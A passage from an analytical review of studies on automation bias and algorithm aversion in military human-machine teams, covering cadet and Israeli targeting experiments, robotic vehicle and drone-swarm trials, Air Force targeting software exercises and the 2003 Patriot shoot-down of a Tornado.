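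If the curve does hold for soldiers, short courses may be risky, because an hour's introduction to AI could move a sceptical beginner to the middle of the scale, where people relied on the algorithm most.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test in May 2025 with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey, conducted in 2022, who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They scored bias and aversion only in the easier rounds, because the harder ones hid a whole feature and left some aircraft impossible to identify.

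Cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, match the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, which partly explains why the percentages are so low. For rounds with wrong advice, a regression by Kahn and colleagues predicts error rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. By either measure, cadets made these errors less than half as often as the public.

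Even the second pair of figures includes people who had no right answer to give up because their first answer was wrong. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the public 52 percent. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, then by a rough estimate cadets gave up a right answer about 11 percent of the time when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about 35 percent. The gap also looks less like a difference in attitudes to machines, since many of the public's right answers must have been lucky guesses, which people have little reason to defend.

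The scores for aversion were almost identical, at 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues had expected cadets to score lower, and they conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. The counts are too weak to support that conclusion, because they seem to include every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer was also right. The advice was right in only about half the rounds, so if the counts covered only refused corrections, a score of 45 percent would mean that nine people in ten had refused one. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

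They also argue that cadets had better calibrated trust. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. That habit would be sensible in service, but it didn't help in this experiment, because chance decided whether the advice was right, regardless of how the adviser was described. Cadets also changed their answers around 40 percent less often than the public, for human and machine advisers alike, so some of their resistance to bad advice may have been a general reluctance to change an answer.

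### Training, selection or prior knowledge

All West Point cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this preparation explains the result. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation because it included no untrained cadets for comparison.

The two groups differed in many ways besides training. West Point selects its students, and the cadets all attended that one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. People studying science or engineering gave 59 percent of the cadets' responses and 36 percent of the public's. Women gave 28 percent of the cadets' responses and 57 percent of the public's. The cadets scored higher on the AI background scale, at 0.41 compared with 0.25 for the public. The surveys were three years apart, and in that time ChatGPT had made AI advice an everyday experience for many students.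 Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted their regression for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, and the gap between the groups remained. This is evidence that prior knowledge of AI does not explain the whole gap. But they could adjust only for what they measured, which did not include admission standards, nationality, the year of the survey or how seriously people take a test sent by their instructor. They say they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference.

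An academy could run a better test at little cost. It could give a randomly chosen half of an incoming class a lesson in checking a machine's advice, then test everyone on the same aircraft and retest them six months later. A second group could get a better display instead of the lesson.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The aircraft quiz tested students and civilians, and its questions involved no casualties. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a decision-support system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when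 a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians or their property).

Two months earlier, Shereshevsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), had described an experiment that found no automation bias. This is almost certainly the same research, so the essay and the article are not two independent findings. He names the same two colleagues and reports the same main findings, and Carnegie later updated his footnote on the experiment because a forthcoming work had appeared. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, lists the same three researchers and describes the comparison they planned.

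Participants assessed intelligence about a possible target and decided whether to approve a strike. They approved more strikes when told that the intelligence came from human officers than when told it came from software. Shereshevsky says this gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. According to the more cautious abstract, explanations reduced the aversion to software and led people to weigh recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader commenting on Schneier's post adds that participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike, and that those who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this second-hand account is correct, the adviser is only one influence on such a decision.

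This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever the software recommends, because it comes from many military personnel using a screen that resembled the real one. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that legal scholars have repeated the assumption so often that it sounds like a finding.

But people who prefer a human adviser may still miss a machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of the strikes that colleagues recommend and 70 percent of those that software recommends. They are warier of the software, but they may still approve most of its wrong recommendations. Wariness can also be reasonable, as when an officer asks for more evidence before approving a strike near a school because he cannot question a program as he could a colleague. His caution counts as algorithm aversion only if the recommendation was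 right.

Added detail that lets an officer check a machine's recommendations should make him approve more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, but detail that merely looks thorough could make him approve more of both. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to plant wrong recommendations and count how many officers approve with and without the added detail.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

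In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested software that puts text labels on objects in a video image. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy had to decide whether to shoot. Fifty-four took part in August 2024 and another 27 that September.

Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a person appeared and produced an object. It was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. A label on the screen was correct, incorrect or absent. The right decision was to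 shoot if the object was a weapon and hold fire if it was not. The second group saw darker, blurred footage because the researchers suspected that the first group had seen too clearly to need the labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference in either group. With clear footage, trainees decided correctly in 78.6 percent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with incorrect ones. With blurred footage, they did best with incorrect labels, at 72.2 percent, presumably by chance.

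Accuracy depended heavily on what the person was holding. For a man in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers estimated that trainees watching clear footage would decide correctly 93.7 percent of the time if he held a rifle and 32.1 percent of the time if he held a camera. With blurred footage, the figure for the camera fell to 19.6 percent. Most trainees would therefore shoot the man with the camera. The researchers had chosen a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects.

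Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that decisions were correct 96.1 percent of the time for holding fire and 68.9 percent for shooting. These figures fit the rest of the results only if they mean that 96.1 percent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 percent of their decisions to shoot. In that case, nearly a third of the shots were at someone unarmed, and the trainees were too quick to fire. An army that relied on the published conclusion might train gunners who already fire too quickly to hesitate even less.

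The finding on labels is also weaker than it sounds. In the blurred version, each set of clips yielded 162 decisions from 27 people. For the rifle-and-camera set, the estimated accuracy in the example above was 87.3 percent with an incorrect label and 69.6 percent with none. That gap of almost 18 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of ordinary size. The analysis also estimated a single average effect of labels within each set, which could have hidden a benefit that occurred only with the strange camera.

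Many trainees reported afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed the first wrong one. With blurred footage, 45.2 percent of responses about incorrect labels described a harmful effect on the decision, though no such effect appeared in the decisions themselves. Trainees were overwhelmingly confident that they had decided correctly, including when they had not.

### Why the findings conflict

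Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Kahn and colleagues counted switches to wrong answers, Shandler and his colleagues compared approval of two sources, and the Australian researchers compared accuracy with and without labels. The same soldier could resist advice from software more than advice from a colleague, still miss some of the software's errors, and ignore a label when he can see the object himself.

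The machines also made unusually many mistakes. In the aircraft quiz the advice was wrong about half the time, no better than chance. Half of the Australian labels were wrong, and the trainees noticed. A weapon that erred so often would never enter service. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People are probably most sceptical when a machine makes many errors in a few minutes, which is also what makes an experiment easy to run. Bainbridge's plant operator works in the opposite conditions, seeing a real fault perhaps once a year.

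Time and detail probably matter as well, because they let people check the advice. The aircraft quiz allowed seven or ten seconds for a first look. The Australian trainees had about 20 seconds, and several complained that the clips dragged. The Israeli participants were judging intelligence they had not gathered, and having more detail about it changed how they treated the software.

High stakes seem to make people warier of machines. The Israeli results fit this, since the preference for human officers was strongest when a strike would do the most harm. But the stakes were imaginary in all of these experiments, and the participants were not under fire. Fear might make a crew rely more on the machine or ignore its advice, and these experiments cannot show which.

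Choosing participants involves trade-offs. Serving personnel know the work, which students do not, but they also bring habits, loyalties and, in Israel's case, feelings about an enemy they were fighting. Cadets are useful for predicting what a new lieutenant will do, but they are a poor guide to the behavior of a sergeant who has watched the same radar for ten years. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with sergeants and mid-career officers.

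Research outside the armed forces is less favourable to human checking. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. This shortfall appeared in decision tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed more promise.

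When people outperformed the AI, combining the two tended to give better results than either alone. But adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, as in the worked example, where the pair got 85 aircraft right and the machine alone would have got 90. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad.

This weakens the case for keeping a person in the loop to improve accuracy. As targeting software gets better at classifying objects, the human check will more often reduce accuracy on the cases the software was built for. The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, when AI was weaker, so the problem has probably grown. However, the average is a weaker guide to war, where an operator who lowers accuracy by a few points on ordinary days may still be worth keeping for when the enemy tries a new decoy. There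 may also be good moral or legal reasons for having a person decide, even if that reduces accuracy.

### Failures these designs miss

Participants in all of these experiments had something to respond to, so none of the experiments could detect errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. To fill it, researchers would need to have people watch a quiet screen for hours before a threat appeared unannounced, which is expensive and tedious. The Patriot crews involved in shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003 worked under conditions much closer to those than to a twelve-minute survey.

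Participants also decided alone, whereas operators in service have commanders, rules and perhaps quotas. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, and testing individuals for bias will not reveal it. According to a Georgia Tech (2026) commentary, lax rules of engagement probably mattered more in Gaza than automation bias did. Experimenters could test this by giving two groups the same software but different orders.

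Experiments also leave out blame. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people lean on a machine because it lets them feel less guilty if things go wrong. Another article from the Australian Army Research Centre reports the related fear that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care. Participants who know that no one will die and no one will investigate have no blame to shift onto the machine. Experimenters could partly make up for this by having some participants defend their decisions to an officer afterwards.

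The number of recommendations also matters. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find a hundred legitimate targets in a year and software finds fifty in a day. Suppose operators wrongly approve 2 percent of recommendations in both cases. The analysts' list would then lead to two wrong strikes a year, and the software's list to one every day. An experiment that measured only the error rate would show no difference. Shereshevsky has a broader worry, that even if every strike is lawful, the strikes can add up to far more destruction than an army could once have managed.

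The hardest failure to detect is the triage trap, in which software removes options before anyone sees them. Suppose a program screens 1,000 vehicles and passes 20 to an operator, who judges all 20 correctly and shows neither automation bias nor aversion. His score would be perfect even if the program had dropped three rocket launchers among the other 980 vehicles.

The same can happen with courses of action. A program may offer an officer three ways to strike a building, and he may carefully choose the least harmful. But he may still miss a better option, such as waiting until evening when the building is empty, if the program left it off the list. Standard experiments cannot detect this because they begin with the recommendation. Researchers would have to compare officers who see the shortlist with officers who see everything, or put known targets and civilians among the discarded items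 and check whether anyone asks for them.

Training is of limited use here because operators cannot learn to judge items that never appear on the screen. Instructors can teach them to ask what the program has left out, but the display must then provide that information, for instance by giving the number of discarded items and the reasons, and by mixing a random few of them into the operator's list. Otherwise the log will record 20 human decisions, even though the launchers escaped because of a filter setting that someone else chose months before.

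## What trials with soldiers and robots found

Trials with military crews are closer to real service than an aircraft quiz is, because the crew works together for days, the robots break down, and people may play the enemy. But researchers have much less control over these trials. The machine, the crew and the mission often change together, so a trial can seldom show which of them produced a result.

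### Two weeks with a mixed formation

In a study dated 30 September 2026, the US Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers operate a simulated formation for two weeks against an opposing force controlled by people. According to Military Times, the formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future Army aircraft and a shared stock of "launched effects", the Army's term for small drones released from a larger vehicle. The reported changes were in how the crew worked rather than in the machines. The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

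Stable ratings are encouraging, since a crew close to its limit would probably report more strain, but they have several possible causes. The machines may have handled the extra work. The soldiers may have become faster with practice, in which case a new crew would find the later missions hard. Or the soldiers may have kept their effort steady by doing less, such as glancing at a target they would have studied a week earlier.

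Workload ratings also depend on what people have just been doing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 civilians seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just grown by two or four drones, they generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size had not changed. When it had just shrunk slightly, they tended to rate their workload higher. Accuracy followed no clear pattern in either case. When the swarm grew by eight drones, people made more mistakes, but the differences in their workload ratings largely disappeared.

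The effects were modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from running a formation. But if the Army's missions became harder gradually, the soldiers' ratings could have stayed level for the same reason. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with counts of missed targets, wrong identifications and late responses.

Using thirteen soldiers for four vehicles and some small drones saves little, if any, manpower, unless they worked in shifts.

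The laboratory's companion study examined autonomous reconnaissance and screening, or watching an area or a flank to give warning of the enemy. It identified trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load as subjects for further research. Including cognitive load seems to conflict with the reported finding of stable workload. Both can be true if soldiers could manage the load in the missions tested but might not when the radio links fail, which is when a screening force most needs to know what its robots have seen.

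### Robotic combat vehicles

Soldiers had worked with real versions of such vehicles years earlier, in a 2020 trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which involved 12 soldiers from one platoon. Four of them operated two armoured vehicles that had been converted into control stations. The other eight formed four crews, each of which drove and fired a robotic vehicle from inside one of the stations. The machines were early prototypes, and the soldiers were new to them and had trained specially to use them.

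Each crew fired in seven engagements and needed 70 out of 100 points to qualify in each. Two crews qualified in all seven and another in six. The least experienced crew qualified in three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets. All four crews had the same type of vehicle, so the gap suggests practice mattered, although one weak crew is limited evidence.

The good scores are weaker evidence for the automation because soldiers did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automatic functions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the robots rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average and their autonomous capability at 1.43. Gunners gave average ratings of 3.50 and 2.00. The operators had good reasons for their low ratings, since the vehicles had technical faults and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. Calling this algorithm aversion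 would be unfair, because it is reasonable for a soldier not to use a slow and unreliable function.

The gunners' low rating for autonomy is harder to explain, because they did not use the automatic driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up the opinion from the operators. If so, one crew member's bad experience with a robot can affect how the whole crew uses it, and training operators individually will not address this.

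The scoring was also biased toward fast firing, because evaluators based each score on how quickly the crew engaged its targets. That is reasonable on a firing range, where every target is hostile, but a crew that paused to confirm that a target was hostile would lose points. An army that used such scores to choose between displays might therefore choose the one that encouraged hasty firing.

Later trials moved from ranges to manoeuvres. At a training centre in 2021, the regiment that played the enemy against a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division received eight-wheeled robots from the same programme and sent them on dangerous missions (Breaking Defense, 2021). In the summer of 2024, the planned organisation had to change. The Army had expected a unit to need two control vehicles for two robots, but Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) reported that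 one unit decided it needed three. The robots were meant to take soldiers out of danger, and they may well do so, but this unit needed more crewed vehicles than it had robots.

The Army still intends to field mixed units. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Have First Human-Machine Integrated Formation Platoons In FY '27* gave fiscal 2027 as the approximate date for the first platoons. In October 2026 the Army announced a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. According to Military Times, the command will prioritize buying and fielding autonomous combat vehicles and several other types of systems by fiscal 2028.

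Two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue in Military Times that brigades should train at home with large numbers of autonomous systems before the technology is perfected, so that they can discover the failures and refine their tactics. The 2024 trial supports their view, since nobody had foreseen the third control vehicle. But experience at Fort Carson suggests that soldiers who first use a robot while it is unreliable learn to work around it, and may keep doing so after the manufacturer has fixed it.

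### A hundred vehicles and one commander

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried for a far higher ratio of robots to people in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

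The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. For tasks outside the plan, the commander could point at a building and order the swarm to survey it, and software would choose suitable vehicles nearby. Drones flew home by themselves when their batteries ran low.

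Two commanders took turns. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate several kinds of workload. The table gives the average rating for mental load, converted to a scale of 1 to 100, for shifts with a steady number of real vehicles.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commanders | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Rated mental load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th, morning | One | 55 | 25 | 37 |
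| 13th, afternoon | One | 74 | 20 | 41 |
| 16th, morning | One | 91 | 30 | 49 |
| 17th, afternoon | One | 31 | 0 | 27 |
| 18th, morning | One | 27 | 0 | 33 |
| 18th, afternoon | Two | 140 | 50 | 38 (one commander's ratings) |

Workload rose much less than proportionally with the size of the swarm. The team flew nearly four times as many vehicles on the 16th as on the afternoon of the 17th, but the workload rating was less than twice as high. This is expected when a person gives orders to groups. In terms of the robots-per-operator formula, a single instruction kept many vehicles busy for a long time. Nerves probably added to the load on the 16th, because distinguished visitors were watching and the team launched every vehicle it had. The largest swarm had two commanders, who divided the town between them.

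Adams and colleagues also estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates reached the level they classed as overload, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. In the abstract, however, they wrote that the commanders crossed that threshold "frequently". Both descriptions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what was happening in those 32 minutes, because overload would do little harm in quiet periods but could be disastrous during attacks.

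The estimate is also less precise than it looks. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers took visual load, arguably the most important kind here, from an existing model of a different task. The noise meter kept failing, and on the five shifts when it recorded anything, it captured only about a fifth of the readings. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average.

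Self-ratings and sensors sometimes moved in opposite directions. On the visitors' day, the commander's combined rating fell from 46 at 10:30 to 39 at 10:43, while the sensor estimate rose from 52 to 61, just past the overload threshold of 60. Neither number is an exact measure of workload, because excitement also raises the heart rate and a busy person may rate their effort without much thought. But a trial that collected only ratings, as the Army's two-week simulation seems to have done, would have shown only the fall in workload.

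The commanders' remarks are more useful to a designer than the totals. When the software could not choose vehicles automatically, picking them one by one took all the commanders' attention. Placing a waypoint within two feet of an object was painstaking. Conversations with teammates outside the headset distracted them. The radio network once fell behind, leaving vehicle positions on the display half a minute or more out of date. The commander, who later called this "flying blind", kept issuing orders.

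The episode also matters for accountability, because if one of those vehicles had attacked the wrong house, the log would have recorded an order from a person who knew the map was wrong.

The crew and the machine had both adapted to an extreme degree. The two commanders were developers who had worked on the project since 2017, and they practised with the interface for three to eight hours a week. They could also have tools added to the interface during the exercise. Testing the system with an infantry sergeant who had taken only a short course would be very different.

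The swarm's recognition task was also easy. Printed square codes stood in for enemies, civilians, bombs and clues, and a correctly read code identified the object with certainty. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition, with its false alarms and degrees of confidence, could increase the commander's workload. The exercise is therefore good evidence that one trained person can move about a hundred vehicles around a town, but very weak evidence about whether that person could judge what the vehicles found.

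In October 2026, DARPA tested four ground vehicles in open country at Fort Knox, Kentucky, as part of its RACER programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. An operator received a tip and satellite imagery and sent the vehicles to search. One scouted ahead and two others moved up to support it. After a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away, the fourth vehicle came over a ridge to inspect the result. The vehicles drove and detected targets by themselves, but they could fire only when a person approved.

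After five years of work, people no longer have to drive the machine. The October trial showed little about how a crew would need to change, because serving soldiers were not due to take part until December. Tom's Hardware reported no workload figures. Comparing four vehicles with OFFSET's hundred is misleading, because the number of targets to check matters more to an operator who must approve every shot than the number of vehicles moving. Four vehicles that find targets quickly could overload an operator sooner than ninety that are photographing walls.

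### A robot dog at West Point

Field exercises can also show whether soldiers will use a robot when nobody orders them to. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a summer exercise in which 357 West Point cadets could use Spot, a bright yellow four-legged robot. About three-quarters of the cadets had never used a robot in military training. Researchers explained Spot in a couple of minutes and let each platoon decide what to do with it.

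Cadets gave Spot orders in ordinary speech, such as telling it to crouch behind a tree. A researcher steered the robot by remote control while the cadets believed it understood them, a method called "Wizard of Oz". The team chose this method because it wanted the robot to behave consistently in an exercise that counted towards the cadets' grades.

Some platoons had to carry out a raid, a quick strike on a group of buildings. They rolled their eyes at first, and some abandoned the robot or never gave it an order. But many eventually sent it ahead to look at the objective, then to climb stairs and clear rooms. Most of the cadets who came to trust it did so only near the end. Other platoons had to make an attack that began with a long march through thick woods. Some of these cadets were keen at first, and one compared Spot to the Terminator. But they left it behind after finding that it was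 noisy enough to warn the enemy, slower than they were and bad at crossing rough ground.

Both missions used the same robot and similar cadets, so the task explains most of the difference. Segars and Rovira describe the change in trust through quotations instead of scores, which means its size cannot be judged, but its direction is clear and suggests a different remedy for each group. Platoons on the raid needed more time with the robot before the mission, because it could do the job and they found that out too late. Training would not have helped the platoons in the woods, who needed a quieter and faster robot and were right to leave this one behind.

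The hidden researcher strengthens this second point. A person was interpreting the orders given to Spot and could understand a vague one better than its own software would have, but the cadets still gave up on the robot because of its legs and its noise. The same setup weakens the evidence from the raid, where the cadets were learning to trust a robot that understood them as well as a person. They might have lost that trust at once if a robot running on its own software had misheard an order in front of a defended building.

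### Displays that explain the robot

One way to help people trust a robot appropriately is to show them the basis for its decisions. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory have developed displays that can show an operator the robot's plan, the reasoning behind it and how uncertain it is. If a ground robot recommends the river road, for example, the display might show the route on a map, along with the reason for choosing it, that the bridge on the shorter route is under enemy observation, and a source of uncertainty, that the latest image of the river road is six hours old. An operator who has just heard of a flood can then see why the recommendation is wrong.

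Such a display changes the machine and gives the operator more to read. It is worth having only if it improves decisions enough to justify the extra time and effort.

In an experiment described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, participants watched several soldier-robot teams respond to events. The soldiers always responded correctly, but the robots sometimes misunderstood. Every robot explained what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decisions. This extra explanation did not make up for a robot's mistakes. The robot's reliability determined how much participants trusted it and how reliable they expected it to be in future.

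The Australian trainees similarly said they stopped trusting the labels on a gunner's screen after the first wrong one. But the participants who watched the robot only gave ratings and had no recommendation to accept or refuse. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the extra logic would have helped them catch the robot's error before it mattered, which is the main reason for displaying it.

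Soldiers may also object to the time that supervision takes. In a trial described in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with robot teammates. Several said that human control was important but should not mean approving one robot action after another. In response, the designers added a requirement to limit communication with the human. They also suggested exercising more of the control before the mission starts, by settling what the robot may do.

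This is a sensible change to the machine, and it also shifts responsibility away from the soldier beside it. If a commander sets the limits in advance and the robot acts within them, the soldier has fewer actions to approve and answer for. The limits then need the scrutiny that each action would otherwise have received.

### Eight seconds or sixteen minutes

The US Air Force has also tested software that recommends how to attack a target, in a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second exercise, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team designed software around the operators by first watching crews do this work unaided. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

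The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, an officer on the team that ran the exercise, on the results. Software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, Claude said it could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would block the sensor's view. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected that a person would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

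The comparison should include the time for that review. If a crew needs a minute and a half to check each of ten options, checking takes 15 minutes, which uses up nearly all of the time saved. The crew could stop at the first sound option, but then the other nine are of little use. It would still save time if the software made checking quick, for instance by showing the weather over the target beside each weapon's limits. A fair score for the exercise would include both the time from receiving a target to having an option that an expert judges sound and the share of unsound options that the crew failed to catch.

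The crews in Las Vegas could recognise a bad match because they had spent their careers making good ones by hand. A crew that has only chosen from the software's list may not consider the cloud. Bainbridge had the same worry about the people who would succeed the first operators to monitor automated plants.

Officers involved in the exercises use terms for human control loosely. SIGNAL Media quotes one describing software that prepares everything for "the human-on-the-loop, who will then just make some final decisions", and another promising that a human will always be the final decision-maker. A person who makes the final decision is usually called "in the loop" rather than "on the loop", and an Air Force that confuses the two could buy a system with the wrong default for whether it waits for human approval.

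### An aircraft cockpit that changed overnight

The Army still uses Wright Field's approach, but now works much faster. For a week in mid-May 2026, pilots and crew from the 101st Airborne Division tried out displays for the MV-75, a tiltrotor that the Army is developing to carry assault troops. Tiltrotor pilots need to watch how much power they are using and how much they have left. According to Heather Douglas of the Army's aviation acquisition office, the pilots flew simulated missions and said what confused them, engineers changed the displays overnight, and the pilots flew the new versions the next day. Several pilots said that grouping the power readings with related performance cues let them make critical decisions faster.

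Here the machine changed, at the stage when changes are easiest to make, and the crew hardly had to adapt. The evidence that the changes worked is weak because it came from the same pilots' comments that drove them, and soldiers do not always perform best with the equipment they prefer. EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* reports that soldiers at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal tried eight controllers for driving and firing from ground robots, and some preferred one type but did better with another. A simulator can easily record how many seconds a pilot takes to notice a shortage of power. A few more days of testing, with half the pilots on the old display and half on the new, would have measured whether the new display helped them notice it sooner.

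### Conditions that favour the machine

Trials with soldiers are expensive, so they are small. The Army Research Laboratory reported on a week of live firing with a robotic vehicle in October 2018 that involved two crews, one from the Army and one from the Marines. With so few crews, a single crew can decide the result. The four crews at Fort Carson scored an average of 567 points out of 700, but without the novices the average would have been 656. If a new display appeared to add 90 points, the reason might be that the crews testing it included no novices.

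The organisations that run the trials usually also want the technology. The second large robotic-vehicle trial, at Fort Hood, was meant to collect data and soldiers' opinions for future decisions on what to buy, according to Aliotta (2022) in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*. The Air Force declared in a press release that the second DASH exercise had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", days before Claude described the options that would not work. In *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (July 2026), the U.S. Army promoted planning software, developed by one of its own laboratories, that could cut work from days or hours to seconds. This interest does not make the results false. Army researchers published the very low trust ratings from Fort Carson, and the Army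 disclosed that its robots needed more soldiers. A sponsor's unwelcome findings deserve more weight than its welcome ones, particularly when the welcome ones are reported without an error count.

A machine looks easier to run than it is when engineers are on hand to help. During OFFSET shifts, team members changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked among the drones with a device that "revived" those the enemy had knocked out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the programme, lists five roles behind that team's swarm: a commander who set the mission but did not control the vehicles, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. The team notes that some of this work existed only because of the experiment. Soldiers would have to do the rest, so an army that planned for one operator per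 hundred drones would have too few people.

Simulation removes other burdens, such as mud, cold hands and the fear of being run over by the robot. Researchers are still studying whether people treat a virtual robot as they would a real one. The Army has funded some of this research, including *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026).

The enemy in a trial is also usually easier than a real one. A printed code standing in for an enemy cannot disguise itself, and OFFSET's network fell behind without anyone trying to jam it. Human opponents, like those in the Army's two-week simulation, are an improvement because they can look for weaknesses in the formation. But even good opponents rarely produce the situation that worries an air-defence crew most, when a friendly aircraft appears on the screen as a missile after weeks of correct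 labels. A two-week trial may not include a single case. Most of the detailed evidence on how crews behave in that situation comes from investigators who reconstructed the minutes before a real crew fired.

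## What accident investigations found

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew that hit the Tornado decided to shoot, but the officer whose order led to the loss of the F-18 only wanted his launchers to be ready.

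### The Tornado

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

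The ministry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. Here the word means that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It does not mean that the computer chose to fire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that in some of the 2003 incidents a Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, which fits the Tornado incident.

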